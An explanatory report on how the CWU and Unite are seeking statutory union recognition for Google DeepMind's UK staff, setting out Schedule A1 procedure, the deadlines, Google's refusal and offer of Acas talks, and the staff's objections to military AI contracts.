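# Union recognition at Google DeepMind in the UK: how the statutory process works

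## Trade union recognition in British law and the parties to this case

Two British trade unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, want the right to negotiate with Google on behalf of UK staff at Google DeepMind, its artificial intelligence division. Google turned down their request in May 2026, talks produced no agreement, and on 12 November 2026 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that can order an employer to negotiate with a union. The CAC must first decide whether to accept the application. On 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that London staff would vote soon, but a vote can come only after the CAC has accepted the application, and she did not mention a decision.

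The campaign grew out of objections to military work. Fortune (2026) reported in May, citing the CWU, that the employees wanted to stop the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military from using Google's AI. They have turned to a general legal procedure, and most of what follows would also apply to shop workers, who use the same one.

### Joining a union and recognising one

Almost anyone who works in Britain may join a trade union without the employer's permission. The union can advise its members, and one of its officials can accompany a member to a disciplinary or grievance hearing. But the union cannot make the employer negotiate, and even a company with hundreds of union members on its staff may decline to discuss pay with it.

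An employer recognises a union when it accepts, by agreement or under a legal order, that the union negotiates for a defined group of workers. This negotiation is called collective bargaining because one set of talks fixes terms for the whole group, including workers who never joined the union.

This group of workers is the bargaining unit. It can be a whole company, one site or a few grades of staff. In 2025, for example, the CWU sought recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Acceptance Decision* (2025) records the union's proposed unit as "All permanent staff, excluding Managers". The boundary matters because the CAC measures union membership within the unit and only workers in the unit can vote.

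An employer can voluntarily recognise a union at any time, for bargaining on whatever subjects the two sides agree. Google has so far refused. AFP's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* reports that a company spokesperson confirmed it had declined the unions' request "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday". The alternative is statutory recognition, which the CAC declares under Schedule A1 to the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*, whether or not the employer agrees. It covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the parties agree to more.

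An employer can still agree to recognise a union voluntarily after the union has applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC). The CAC's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026) records 19 voluntary agreements reached during the statutory process in the year to March 2026, up from 17 the year before, and 76 new recognition applications. The application of 12 November therefore leaves a settlement with Google possible, and may make one more likely.

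### What Acas and the CAC can do

Acas, the Advisory, Conciliation and Arbitration Service, is a state-funded body that helps employers and unions reach agreement. Google offered in May to negotiate through it, as Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reported. An Acas conciliator can carry proposals between the two sides and suggest compromises, but cannot force either side to accept them. Acas also has a formal power under Schedule A1 to issue codes of practice on unions' access to staff during a recognition case and on unfair practices. Unfair practices are conduct, such as bribery, threats or undue influence, that the Schedule forbids both sides from using.

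The Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) makes binding decisions and covers England, Scotland and Wales. It describes its job as resolving collective disputes "either by voluntary agreement or, if necessary, through a legal decision". A panel of three handles each case: the chair or a deputy chair, one member with experience of representing employers and one with experience of representing workers. Most of the deputy chairs are employment judges or practising lawyers. At the end of March 2026, the other members included BT Group's employee relations director on the employers' side and a former national officer of the CWU on the workers' side.

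A CAC panel can accept or refuse an application, decide the bargaining unit, arrange a secret ballot and declare a union recognised. If the parties cannot agree how to conduct their negotiations, the panel can set the method. It can order an employer to give the union access to its staff, and if the employer disobeys, the panel may in some circumstances declare the union recognised for that reason alone.

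The CAC acts only when someone applies to it. A declaration of recognition requires the employer to negotiate but not to agree, so Google could meet recognised unions, hear a pay claim and reject it.

### Where the procedure comes from

Between 1980 and 2000, British law gave unions no procedure for obtaining recognition from an unwilling employer. The Labour Party promised one in its 1997 election manifesto, on the principle that a union should be recognised where a majority of the relevant workforce votes for it. Brightmine's *Statutory trade union recognition (1)* traces the promise through the White Paper *Fairness at Work* to the Employment Relations Act 1999.

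That Act put the main rules in a schedule. It added to the 1992 Act a one-line section 70A, which gives effect to Schedule A1, and the Schedule itself, which ran to 172 paragraphs. Both took effect on 6 June 2000, according to the official notes to the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*. The Schedule is long partly because it repeatedly gives the parties a fixed number of working days to agree and then sets out what the CAC must do if they fail. On union access to staff, for instance, the current text allows 20 working days for negotiation, during which the CAC must try to help, and then 10 working days for the CAC to decide. The CAC can extend either period.

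The Employment Rights Act 2025 became law in December 2025 and brought what Redmond called the first changes to the CAC's legislative framework in over two decades. Until then, a union had to satisfy the CAC at the outset that a majority of the proposed bargaining unit was likely to support recognition, and unions commonly gathered signatures to do this. Unite and the CWU did so at Google. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* told staff that the CAC would want proof of majority support for the two unions' joint bid, and promised that Google would not learn who had signed.

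Since 6 April 2026 an applicant no longer needs such evidence. It must still show that its members make up a minimum share of the proposed unit, currently 10%. Parliament also made ballots easier to win. Further changes followed in October 2026:

- Unions can seek access to the workforce as soon as the CAC accepts an application, where previously they had to wait for the ballot stage.
- Either side can complain of unfair practices from the same early point.
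- The size of the bargaining unit is frozen at the date on which the CAC receives the application, so that later hiring does not alter the arithmetic.

The DeepMind application came after both sets of changes, which makes older accounts of the procedure a poor guide to it.

### The stages in order

1. Request. The union writes to the employer asking for recognition and describing the bargaining unit it wants. The letter has a use later on: under the rules that the Central Arbitration Committee's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) announced, the CAC rejects any application that arrives without it, or without the employer's reply if there was one.
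2. Negotiation. An employer that refuses the request but offers to talk opens a window of 20 working days, which the two sides can extend by agreement. Acas may help.
3. Application. If the talks fail, the union can apply to the CAC.
4. Acceptance. The CAC decides whether the application meets the legal conditions, including the 10% membership test, and may proceed.
5. Bargaining unit. The parties try to agree which workers the union would represent. If they cannot, the CAC decides. Where the result differs from the unit that the union first proposed, the CAC must check that the application is still valid.
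6. Ballot or membership count. If most workers in the unit already belong to the union, the CAC will normally declare recognition without a vote. Otherwise it arranges a secret ballot.
7. Method of bargaining. The employer and the newly recognised union agree how they will negotiate, and the CAC can settle the method if they do not.

The DeepMind case has passed stage 3, but it is hard to say how fast it will move from there. In the Apple case, the CWU applied on 15 May 2025 and the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) dated its acceptance decision 6 June, about three weeks later. A similar interval would put a decision on DeepMind in early December 2026, and it would appear in *CAC outcomes* for the year. But the CAC was expecting more work after April and had recruited more committee members and two more case managers to handle it. Its total of 98 cases of all kinds in 2025/26 was already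 the third highest in its history.

According to Redmond's figures, the CAC accepted most of the applications it considered in 2025/26. In most cases the employer and union then agreed on the bargaining unit themselves, and the CAC had to decide it in 13. It did not have to impose a method of bargaining in any case. These figures cover cases under the old rules, and the easier tests may since have brought in applications with less support, or employers more inclined to resist.

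### The unions

The CWU's members have traditionally worked in the postal service and telecommunications. Its branch for technology workers, United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW), organised at DeepMind. UTAW has no separate standing in the case, so the CWU is the applicant. John Chadfield, a CWU national officer, received the company's reply to the request for recognition. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), a press release of 20 May, put the workforce at DeepMind's London offices at over 1,000, and Steinhorn's later figure is 1,200.

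Unite is one of the largest unions in the UK, with members in most industries. It had worked with the CWU at Google before the DeepMind request, and the two unions jointly organised the petition to Google UK staff.

Only an independent trade union can use Schedule A1. The 1992 Act defines an independent union as one that no employer dominates or controls, and that is not exposed to interference, through money or other means, that tends towards control. A public official called the Certification Officer issues certificates of independence, and a certificate in force conclusively proves a union's independence in any proceedings before the CAC. Without the independence requirement, a company could set up a compliant staff association and have the CAC recognise it.

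An employer could still use a non-independent union to obstruct an independent one, because an existing agreement with one union can prevent the CAC from accepting another's application. The 2025 Act limited this tactic. If an employer signs an agreement with a non-independent union after an independent union has asked for recognition, the CAC may now accept the independent union's application if it applies within a set time.

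### Who employs DeepMind's staff

An application for recognition has to be made against a legal employer, and Google DeepMind is the name of a division. DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company that carries the name, is the wrong company to apply against, because other companies in the group headed by Alphabet, Google's parent, directly employ its workforce, according to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024. Those companies charge it for staff and related expenses, which came to £1,011.9 million that year. DeepMind Technologies Limited supplies research and development to other companies in the group, and its turnover in 2024 was £1,325 million.

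The directors did not name the employing company or companies. Google UK Limited is the most likely one, because Unite and the CWU named it as the employer in an earlier joint application. The Central Arbitration Committee published its *CAC Outcome* (2025) on that application in November 2025. This evidence is not conclusive, since the earlier application may not have covered DeepMind's researchers.

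It matters which company is the employer, because Schedule A1 places duties on the employer, such as handing over workers' names and addresses for a ballot. An application against a company that employs nobody in the proposed unit would fail. An acceptance decision should settle which company is the employer, because the CAC names the parties at the top of each one. In the Cambridge case, the employer was Apple Retail UK Ltd, one company within the Apple group.

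### Why two unions can apply together

Schedule A1 allows a joint application, and most of its provisions refer to "the union (or unions)". Applying jointly helps the CWU and Unite because the CAC counts both unions' members towards the 10% that an application needs, and also when it decides whether most of the bargaining unit are already union members. Separate applications for overlapping groups of staff would have split that membership, and rival applications can also block each other.

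In return, the unions must satisfy the CAC that they will cooperate with each other in a way likely to produce stable and effective bargaining, and that they will bargain together if the employer wishes. Google could therefore insist on a single set of negotiations, and neither union could then hold out for separate talks.

If unions applying jointly ask for an independent person to pass their information to staff early in the case, they also share that person's costs. They can agree the proportions between them, and otherwise they pay equally.

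## Organising at Google UK and DeepMind before May 2026

The CWU and Unite had worked together at Google for about three years before they jointly asked the company in May 2026 to recognise them at DeepMind. They first organised over redundancies and pay across Google's UK business. A campaign against military uses of DeepMind's models gathered support from early 2025, and the request for recognition grew out of it.

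### Layoffs, pay and a petition

Google cut jobs on a large scale in early 2023. According to the CWU's undated campaign page *Google Workers*, British employees set up an organising committee with help from officials of both unions, and dozens of activists delivered letters of concern signed by hundreds of staff. The CWU credits the activists with making Google meet the legal minimum in its UK redundancies. Recognition would have given the unions a firmer place in that process, because an employer planning large-scale redundancies in Britain must consult the union it recognises for the affected staff or, if there is none, other representatives of those staff.

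On an undated recruitment page for Google staff, Unite listed complaints other than job losses: performance management, unclear rules on pay and promotion, the gender pay gap and surveillance of employees.

The joint committee formally launched its campaign for recognition in August 2024. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* (2024) gives the reasons as the 2023 layoffs, continuing reorganisations, pay, the disciplinary and grievance procedures, and GRAD, Google's performance review system. The committee also prepared answers to questions it expected from colleagues, such as whether the Googler Forum, an existing staff forum, was enough, and whether signing a petition could get them laid off. Military work was not among the reasons or the questions.

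The petition asked for bargaining on pay, hours and holidays at Google UK Limited. Unite the Union opened it to anyone Google employed in the UK, but aimed it mainly at people who had joined neither union. At that time the unions still had to prove majority support. They could already count their members as supporters, so they needed signatures from non-members. In a unit of 1,000 workers with 200 union members, they would have wanted about 300 non-members to sign. They asked people who belonged to both unions to tell each one, so that nobody was counted twice.

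Signatories gave their names and job titles, and the form could also ask for a workplace or department. The unions planned to use these details for "workplace mapping" as well, or working out where in the company they had support.

### The application of November 2025

On 21 November 2025, some fifteen months after the campaign's launch, the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) opened a public page for an application by Unite and the CWU against Google UK Limited. Neither the committee on that page nor the unions on their campaign pages stated which staff the application covered. The unions may have applied for only part of the company, because one of the questions the committee answered for staff was "What are the bargaining units in Google?", in the plural. However, the petition was open to the whole UK workforce, which might suggest a company-wide claim. If the application did cover only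 part of the company, it is not known whether that part included DeepMind.

The outcome is also unclear. In April 2026 the CAC's page still had no acceptance decision, only a single document headed "Application Progress". That heading does not prove that the case was still open, because the CAC also used it in *Application Progress* (2025) for a withdrawn complaint in another case.

The application had not led to recognition by May 2026, when a DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that neither Google DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognised union. The CAC had also published no acceptance decision after about five months, although the CWU's application at Apple in Cambridge had reached that stage in about three weeks. The most likely explanation is that the unions withdrew the application, since from April 2026 a new one would no longer need evidence of majority support. Neither the CAC nor the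 unions confirmed a withdrawal on these pages. What happened to the application has some legal importance, because an earlier application can restrict a later one for the same staff.

### The end of Google's pledge on weapons

The DeepMind campaign originated in a 2018 dispute at Google over Project Maven, a US military AI programme. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the company's involvement, several resigned, and Google gave up the contract. It also published AI principles that committed it not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google removed that commitment from its public website in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

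Google defended the change in a blog post by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They argued that democracies should lead the development of AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on it, including for national security. Many DeepMind staff disagreed. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 of them in London were seeking to join the CWU. That was roughly 25% to 30% of the London workforce, based on later estimates of 1,000 to 1,200 people, although seeking to join is a weaker commitment than joining.

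The Communication Workers Union attributes the organising drive to Google's decision to abandon the pledge. The timing fits, since reports of organising appeared about two months later.

### The Israeli and American contracts

Staff also objected to particular customers. Under Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI tools to Israel. Google dismissed dozens of employees who had protested against the project, according to Middle East Eye's *Google DeepMind staff unionise over Israel and US military ties*. In late 2026, Steinhorn interviewed two current DeepMind employees who support the union and a former researcher, Sofia Liguori. She concluded that much of the push to unionise came from concern over the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza. One of the current employees was concerned more broadly about AI helping authoritarian governments, and counted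 the US government among them.

It is less clear what the Israeli military does with DeepMind's models. An employee quoted anonymously in Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* said leadership had repeatedly told staff their work served only administrative purposes. The employee responded that even this would make what they called Israel's genocide of Palestinians "cheaper, faster and more efficient". Even if management's description were accurate, a promise to keep the models out of targeting systems would not satisfy someone who objects to supplying the army at all.

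Google's work for the US military expanded over the same period. On 9 December 2025 the company announced that its Gemini for Government product would power GenAI.mil, a service for the Department of Defense's 3 million personnel. The elected board of the Alphabet Workers Union (2025), a union of Google staff in the United States, said it was "deeply troubled" and appealed to Google's 2018 AI principles.

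In the last week of April 2026, Google made a more contentious agreement, which let the department use Gemini inside classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Critics cited in Nolan's article feared that this could open the way to autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans, with few enforceable limits. More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against using the company's AI for classified work. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others had signed similar agreements. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon responded by ordering the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. DeepMind's staff were therefore asking Google to take a position that had just lost Anthropic a great deal of business.

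Liguori, who had taken part in the union effort, resigned because she believed DeepMind's military contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated systems that can select and kill people within seconds.

Staff had been organising for a year by May 2026, so the Pentagon agreement cannot have started the campaign, though it certainly brought publicity and probably brought in new supporters. News reports in May understandably tied the union's bid closely to the agreement, as the unions wrote to Google within days of it. Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) makes the same connection.

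### How the two campaigns met

UTAW, the CWU's technology branch, had organised with Unite across Google since the layoffs, and DeepMind's staff joined the same branch. When those staff wanted recognition, the branch already had a partner union, an organising committee and experience of applying to the CAC.

The May 2026 request combined elements of the two efforts. It covered only DeepMind, whereas the earlier petition had covered everyone at Google in the UK. Although the staff's public demands concerned weapons, surveillance and ethics, the request kept the petition's subjects of pay, hours and holidays. The unions had little choice, since these are the only subjects on which the CAC can impose bargaining.

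The unions had good reasons to narrow the claim to DeepMind. The CWU said that "unprecedented numbers" of the division's employees had joined in the months before May, and a union's members make up a larger share of the workforce in a small unit where they are concentrated than in a larger one. In a unit of 1,000 people, the 10% membership test requires 100 members. Timing may also have played a part, since the unions sent their letter about four weeks after the easier rules took effect on 6 April.

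The DeepMind organisers have mostly stayed anonymous. The two employees who spoke to Steinhorn said they had drawn partly on Serbia's student movement, which deliberately avoided having a leader. Anonymity protects people who criticise their employer, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how many colleagues the organisers speak for, and the best-known evidence on that is a vote.

### The 98% vote

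In spring 2026 the CWU's members at DeepMind voted on whether to seek recognition, and 98% were in favour. Only CWU members could vote. Unite joined the request for recognition, but neither the CWU nor the press mentioned a parallel vote among Unite's members.

Accounts of what the members voted on differ slightly. The CWU described it as a vote "to seek voluntary recognition", while Middle East Eye reported a vote in favour of "unionising". The CWU's version is more reliable, because it organised the members concerned and because they had already joined a union. They voted for the union to approach Google.

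The date of the vote is also uncertain. The CWU wrote in its press release of 20 May that the vote took place "earlier this month", but the Guardian reported that it was in April. April is more plausible, because newspapers were already reporting the result on 5 May, the day after a public holiday, which would have left very little time for a vote held entirely in May. If the vote was in April, some members may have voted before Google's agreement with the Pentagon became known.

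The CWU did not say how many people voted. The closest thing to a figure is Middle East Eye's unsourced report that "hundreds" of workers had voted to unionise. If 300 people voted, the number reportedly seeking to join a year earlier, 98% would be 294 people, or 29% of a workforce of 1,000 and about 25% of one of 1,200. That would be substantial support for a new union in a technology company, but well short of a majority of staff. If 600 had voted, 98% would be 588 people, a majority of a workforce of 1,000.

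Even an exact turnout figure would be little evidence of what the rest of the staff wanted. People usually join a union during a recognition campaign because they want recognition, so near-unanimity among them is expected. The result does show that members were united behind making a formal request, which some might have thought premature or too risky.

### Google's statement that there had been no vote

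Google responded to the unions' announcement by stating that "At this stage in the process, there has been no vote to unionize." Both this statement and the 98% figure are accurate, because they refer to different votes.

The union consulted its own members about its next step. Schedule A1 does not require such a vote before a union writes to an employer, and the employer has no part in it. Google was referring to the ballot that the CAC can arrange later in the procedure, in which the whole bargaining unit can vote, including opponents of the union. DeepMind had not had such a ballot as of May 2026, and the CWU did not claim that it had. On 20 May the CWU said it expected a formal ballot of staff "in the coming months".

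The word "unionise" caused much of the confusion. It can mean that individuals join a union, that they ask their employer to recognise it, or that the union gains the right to negotiate. American readers will probably take a "vote to unionize" in the last sense, because US unions often win bargaining rights through an election among the whole group of workers. Fortune, an American magazine, used the phrase in its headline and later added Google's statement and more details of the voting to the article. The unions had also used the word "vote" loosely before. The CWU urged staff to "Vote YES" on its page about the Google-wide campaign, with a link to the petition.

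Google's statement did not mention that a vote had taken place, which was convenient for the company. The 98% figure, seen on its own, could have suggested that nearly all of DeepMind's London staff had backed the unions. The result has no legal force for the CAC. Its 10% test depends on union membership, and the CWU has not published its membership at DeepMind.

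## The letter of 5 May 2026 and Google's reply

On 5 May 2026, the CWU and Unite wrote to Google to request recognition, after the CWU's members at DeepMind had voted to seek it. Google replied on 19 May that it would not recognise the unions but would meet them through Acas. Under Schedule A1, a union cannot apply to the CAC until it has asked the employer for recognition and allowed time for an answer, and a mistake in the request can cause the application to fail months later.

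### What the unions asked for

The letter went to Google's management. A company spokesperson told Nolan that "Google UK" had received it, and that the request for recognition covered "Google DeepMind UK employees". This fits the view that Google UK Limited is the employer, though press officers often use company names imprecisely.

The unions wanted to represent at least 1,000 staff attached to DeepMind's London office, according to Computer Weekly. That is about one in seven of Google's UK workforce, which Reuters put at 7,000.

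John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology workers, kept the letter cordial in addressing Google, which might still agree to recognition. "I hope that recourse to the statutory procedure will not prove necessary," he wrote, adding that he looked forward to working with Google "in a spirit of co-operation". He was much harsher in a statement for journalists and supporters, where he said staff could now demand that Google "stop circling the ethical drain of military-industrial contracts".

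The letter gave Google ten working days to recognise the unions or agree to mediated negotiations, after which the unions would begin a formal legal process. Their next step would be an application to the CAC, not to a court, although Alliance News called the process "formal legal proceedings". Two weeks later, Google offered talks through Acas, which was one of the options in the letter.

### The staff's demands

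Alongside the letter, the CWU publicised four demands from the staff:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and by the US military
- the return of Google's abandoned commitment on weapons and surveillance
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for each employee to refuse work on a project for moral reasons

The demand about Israel and the US military would cost Google the most, because it would have to give up existing customers. The demand covers every use of the technology, including the administrative uses that management had described to staff.

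Restoring the old commitment would be a narrower change. The CWU summarised it as a promise "not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools", but the original ruled out surveillance tools only if the surveillance violated internationally accepted norms. Under it, Google could still sell payroll or email software to an army.

An ethics body's power would depend on who appointed its members and whether it could block a contract or only advise. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff might regain influence through "a seat at the table", and suggested this could be in the ethics review, in deployment decisions or even on Alphabet's board.

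A right to refuse would leave all the contracts in place, but it would let engineers who did not want to work on a military project decline without losing their jobs. If enough engineers refused, they could also slow a project down, which may be one reason for an employer to resist granting the right.

In its press release of 20 May, the Communication Workers Union listed the ethics body and the right of refusal as demands, and said the abandoned commitment had prompted the campaign. It did not repeat the demand about Israel and the US military. The union may have wanted a milder tone just before talks. Staff had not necessarily dropped the demand, and AFP still listed all four demands that day.

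Google's public statements in May did not address the demands, none of which concerns pay, hours or holidays.

### What makes a request valid

The *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* sets out the conditions for a request in paragraphs 4 to 9 of Schedule A1. A request is valid only if:

- the employer receives it
- it is in writing
- it identifies the union or unions and the bargaining unit
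- it states that the union is making it under Schedule A1
- each union has a certificate of independence
- the employer, together with any associated employers, has at least 21 workers

The statement about Schedule A1 distinguishes a formal request from the letters unions often write to employers to propose a meeting or some kind of relationship, which do not start the legal timetable. Chadfield's mention of "the statutory procedure" and the deadline of ten working days both suggest that the unions had drafted a formal request, and Google replied as if it had received one.

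The minimum of 21 workers exempts small businesses. It applies to the employer's whole workforce, not only to the bargaining unit, and a part-time worker counts as one. An employer can meet it either on the day it receives the request or on average over the 13 weeks ending that day. A firm that had 24 workers for ten weeks and 15 for the last three would have an average of 21.9, so a union could still send it a valid request. Google's UK staff alone easily exceed the minimum. People who work for its American parent count only if they ordinarily work in Great Britain, because the Schedule disregards the overseas staff of associated companies incorporated abroad.

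The certificates should not be a problem either. The CAC accepted the CWU's application at Apple in 2025, which it could not have done if the union had no certificate, and Unite is a large, long-established union.

A union does not have to tell the employer how many members it has. The CAC applies the 10% membership test later, when it considers an application. Google therefore may not have known, when it answered the letter, whether the unions had signed up a tenth of DeepMind's staff or most of them.

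The CAC's current guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, which covers applications received from 30 October 2026, tells unions to describe the bargaining unit in identical terms in the request and the application, unless the parties have agreed on a different unit in the meantime. It also advises unions to send the request by a method that lets them verify receipt. If a CAC panel finds that the request was invalid, it must reject the application. The union can then start again with a new letter, but it will have lost the time since the first one.

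### The ten working days

Paragraph 10 of Schedule A1 gives every employer ten working days to respond to a request for recognition, starting on the day after it receives the request. The unions took the deadline in their letter from this rule and could not have shortened it, though news reports presented it as a term set by the unions.

Weekends, bank holidays, Christmas Day and Good Friday do not count as working days. If Google received the letter on Tuesday 5 May, the ten working days it had to reply ran from Wednesday 6 May to the end of Tuesday 19 May. Google replied on 19 May.

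The deadline depends on when Google received the letter. Reports from the time suggest 5 May, though Google said that day only that it had "recently" received it. If the letter had arrived on Friday 1 May, the tenth working day would have been Monday 18 May, even allowing for the bank holiday on 4 May. Google's reply would then have been a day late, and the unions could have gone straight to the CAC, but neither side appears to have treated the reply as late.

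### How an employer can answer

An employer can agree, refuse, say nothing, or refuse the request but offer to negotiate. The table applies these options to DeepMind, assuming Google received the letter on 5 May.

| Google's answer by 19 May | What happens next | Earliest date for an application to the CAC |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to the bargaining unit and to recognition | The unions can begin bargaining, and the recognition procedure stops | None needed |
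| Refuses | The unions can apply | 20 May |
| Does not answer | The unions can apply | 20 May |
| Refuses, but offers to negotiate | The two sides have a further 20 working days for talks | 18 June |

An employer faces no legal penalty for ignoring a request for recognition, but it cannot delay the union by doing so, because silence has the same consequence as a refusal.

Agreement at this stage would have been voluntary recognition, although the CAC sometimes calls it "semi-voluntary" because it follows a formal request. If Google had agreed and the two sides had then failed to settle how they would negotiate, either could have asked the CAC to specify a method. The Schedule does not give that option to a union that gains recognition through a purely informal approach.

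An employer that offers to negotiate delays the union's application. The Schedule provides that the parties "may" conduct negotiations, but it does not require the employer to make a proposal, attend a minimum number of meetings or explain its objections. The union must wait for the negotiation period to end even if the talks are clearly making no progress.

### Google's reply

DeepMind's senior leadership wrote to Chadfield on 19 May. According to the Communication Workers Union, the leadership rejected voluntary recognition but said it would continue discussions through Acas.

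The next day, a Google spokesperson told Reuters that the company had declined to bargain on pay, hours and holiday but had offered to meet through Acas, "which is a standard next step". The spokesperson added that Google continued to value its "constructive and direct dialogue" with employees.

The word "direct" was new, as Google had spoken on 5 May of "constructive dialogue with employees". Employers who oppose recognition commonly use "direct" to mean without a union, and Reuters noted that large technology companies say they prefer direct dialogue to collective bargaining. If Google meant it this way, it offered to meet the unions and indicated in the same statement that it preferred to deal with staff without them.

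AFP and Reuters began their reports with Google's refusal, while the CWU announced that workers would "enter recognition talks with management", called this "an historic first" and welcomed Google's offer. The union's account was accurate, but a hurried reader could have thought Google was moving towards recognising the unions. Google had agreed to discuss recognition but had not accepted it in principle, and it could refuse again after the talks without giving a reason.

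The CWU also expected the discussions to lead to a formal ballot, although under the Schedule the procedure ends without one if talks succeed. The union may already have doubted that Google would agree to recognition, or it may have hoped that the two sides would agree to hold a ballot, which they were free to do.

### The twenty working days

Google's offer to negotiate opened a second period of 20 working days, which began on Wednesday 20 May, the day after the first period ended. Monday 25 May was a bank holiday and did not count, so without an extension the second period ended on Wednesday 17 June.

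The second period starts only after the full ten working days, however early the employer replies, so Google gained no time by waiting until the last day. If Google had replied on 7 May, the talks could have begun sooner, but the unions would still have had to wait until 18 June to apply.

The two sides can extend the second period by agreement, as often as they like. A union that thinks the employer is stalling can refuse an extension and apply to the CAC on the next working day.

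The legal purpose of these talks is to agree on a bargaining unit and on recognition. For DeepMind, that meant deciding which staff the unions would represent and whether Google would negotiate with them. The parties could also discuss military contracts, but Google did not have to do so to keep its offer open.

If the parties agree on the bargaining unit but not on recognition, the union can still apply to the CAC, which then has to decide only whether most workers in the unit support the union. Without agreement on the unit, the CAC must also decide whether the proposed unit is appropriate, which can take a long time in a company with many teams and job titles.

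A union that narrows its proposed bargaining unit during talks risks a delay if the talks fail. Suppose a union proposes to represent all the engineers at a site, then drops team leaders in the hope of a deal because the employer objects to including them. If the employer still doesn't agree on a unit, the union can't use its original letter to support an application that leaves out team leaders. According to the CAC's guidance, it should send the employer a fresh request, which restarts the ten working days. Unions therefore have a reason to make concessions on the unit conditional on a full agreement.

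Schedule A1 sets no deadline for applying once the talks have failed. But a union must apply within 20 working days of the end of the negotiating period to be protected against a blocking agreement between the employer and a non-independent union. For DeepMind, this limit would have fallen on 15 July if the parties had not extended the talks. This would matter only if Google had signed such an agreement, and there is no sign that it did.

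### Refusing help from Acas

An employer that offers to negotiate can also propose that the parties ask Acas to assist. If the union rejects a timely proposal, or fails to accept it within ten working days, paragraph 12 of Schedule A1 bars the union from applying to the CAC.

The employer has ten working days to make the proposal, counted from the day after it tells the union that it is willing to negotiate. Here that period ran from 20 May to 3 June. Google offered to meet through Acas in its letter of 19 May, so the unions had until 3 June to respond. If Google had waited until 3 June to make the offer, the unions would have had until 17 June to accept, which was also the last day of the negotiating period.

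Paragraph 12 refers to a proposal made within a period that starts on the day *after* the employer offers to negotiate. Google made its offer and its proposal on the same day, so read literally, the bar might not apply. A CAC panel could well reject that reading, since it would leave the employer worse off for acting promptly, and the unions had little reason to test it. The CWU publicly welcomed the offer on 20 May, and the talks went ahead.

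The government's guide for companies, *Employers*, says they have ten days to suggest bringing in Acas, but does not mention what happens to a union that declines. Unions will usually know about this consequence. An older version of the Central Arbitration Committee's *Part 1 Application Form* required the applicant to state whether the employer had proposed Acas and whether the union had agreed.

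The rule gives unions a strong incentive to try conciliation before they ask for a binding decision. It is also one-sided, because an employer that refuses a union's proposal to involve Acas faces no penalty. Acas cannot assist under this provision unless both sides request it. The bar applies only where the employer has offered to negotiate, not where it has refused outright or failed to answer.

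A union barred by the rule could probably still seek recognition later. The rule blocks an application based on the request in question, and nothing in the conditions for a valid request appears to prevent the union from sending another. But it would have to go through the waiting periods again, and the employer could easily argue that the union had refused to talk.

A union that accepts Acas's help can still reject every proposal from the talks and apply to the CAC once the negotiating period has ended.

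### A standard next step or a delay

Google called its offer "a standard next step", while Reuters reported that the company was "delaying a potential statutory process that could force recognition". Both descriptions are accurate. Schedule A1 expressly allows an employer to refuse a request and offer talks, and it names Acas as the body that can help. The unions had also asked for mediated negotiations if Google would not recognise them. But the offer meant that the unions could not apply to the CAC until 18 June. If Google had simply refused, they could have applied on 20 May.

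That is a delay of about four weeks, the most that Google could impose without the unions' consent. The unions applied on 12 November, 21 weeks after 18 June. The rules on negotiation can explain that longer wait only if the unions agreed to extend the talks. The unions could also have chosen to wait after the talks failed.

A few weeks' delay can still hurt a union because interest in the campaign may fade, supporters may leave the company, and the employer has more time to put its case to staff. The unions had attracted wide press coverage with their request in early May, days after the Pentagon agreement, and could not count on the same attention in mid-June.

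They could also use the time to recruit. The CWU said it was confident that more workers would come to see the need for a union while the discussions continued, and every new member would count towards the CAC's tests. Applying later also brought a legal advantage, because an application in June would have come before the October changes on access to staff.

Google's wording in May is weak evidence of its intentions, because an employer that hoped for a deal and one that wanted to stall could have sent much the same letter. Its conduct in the talks is better evidence, but the two sides disagree about it. By November, Chadfield was complaining of an "administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google maintained that it had acted in good faith from the start, according to a WIRED report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

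## The talks with Google and the application of 12 November 2026

Google offered talks on 19 May 2026, and they began on 1 July. Without an extension, the negotiating period would have ended on 17 June, before the two sides had met, so the unions must either have agreed to extend it or have let the date pass without applying to the CAC. The unions were evidently prepared to wait, although John Chadfield of the CWU called the first meeting a waste of time.

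### The first meeting

DeepMind sent HR representatives to the meeting but no senior executives. *Google DeepMind Unionization Talks Are Off to a Rocky Start* (Khalili, 2026) lists the others present as union officers, employees involved in the campaign and a third-party "arbitrator". If that refers to Acas, the term is misleading, because Acas was there to conciliate and could not impose an outcome.

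Chadfield said that negotiations had "stalled at an early stage" and that the absence of senior management suggested the company was not engaging in good faith. Al Verney, a DeepMind spokesperson, denied that the talks had stalled. Verney said that the first step was "to define who the unions want to represent", that the parties had agreed how to do this, and that the appropriate people had attended.

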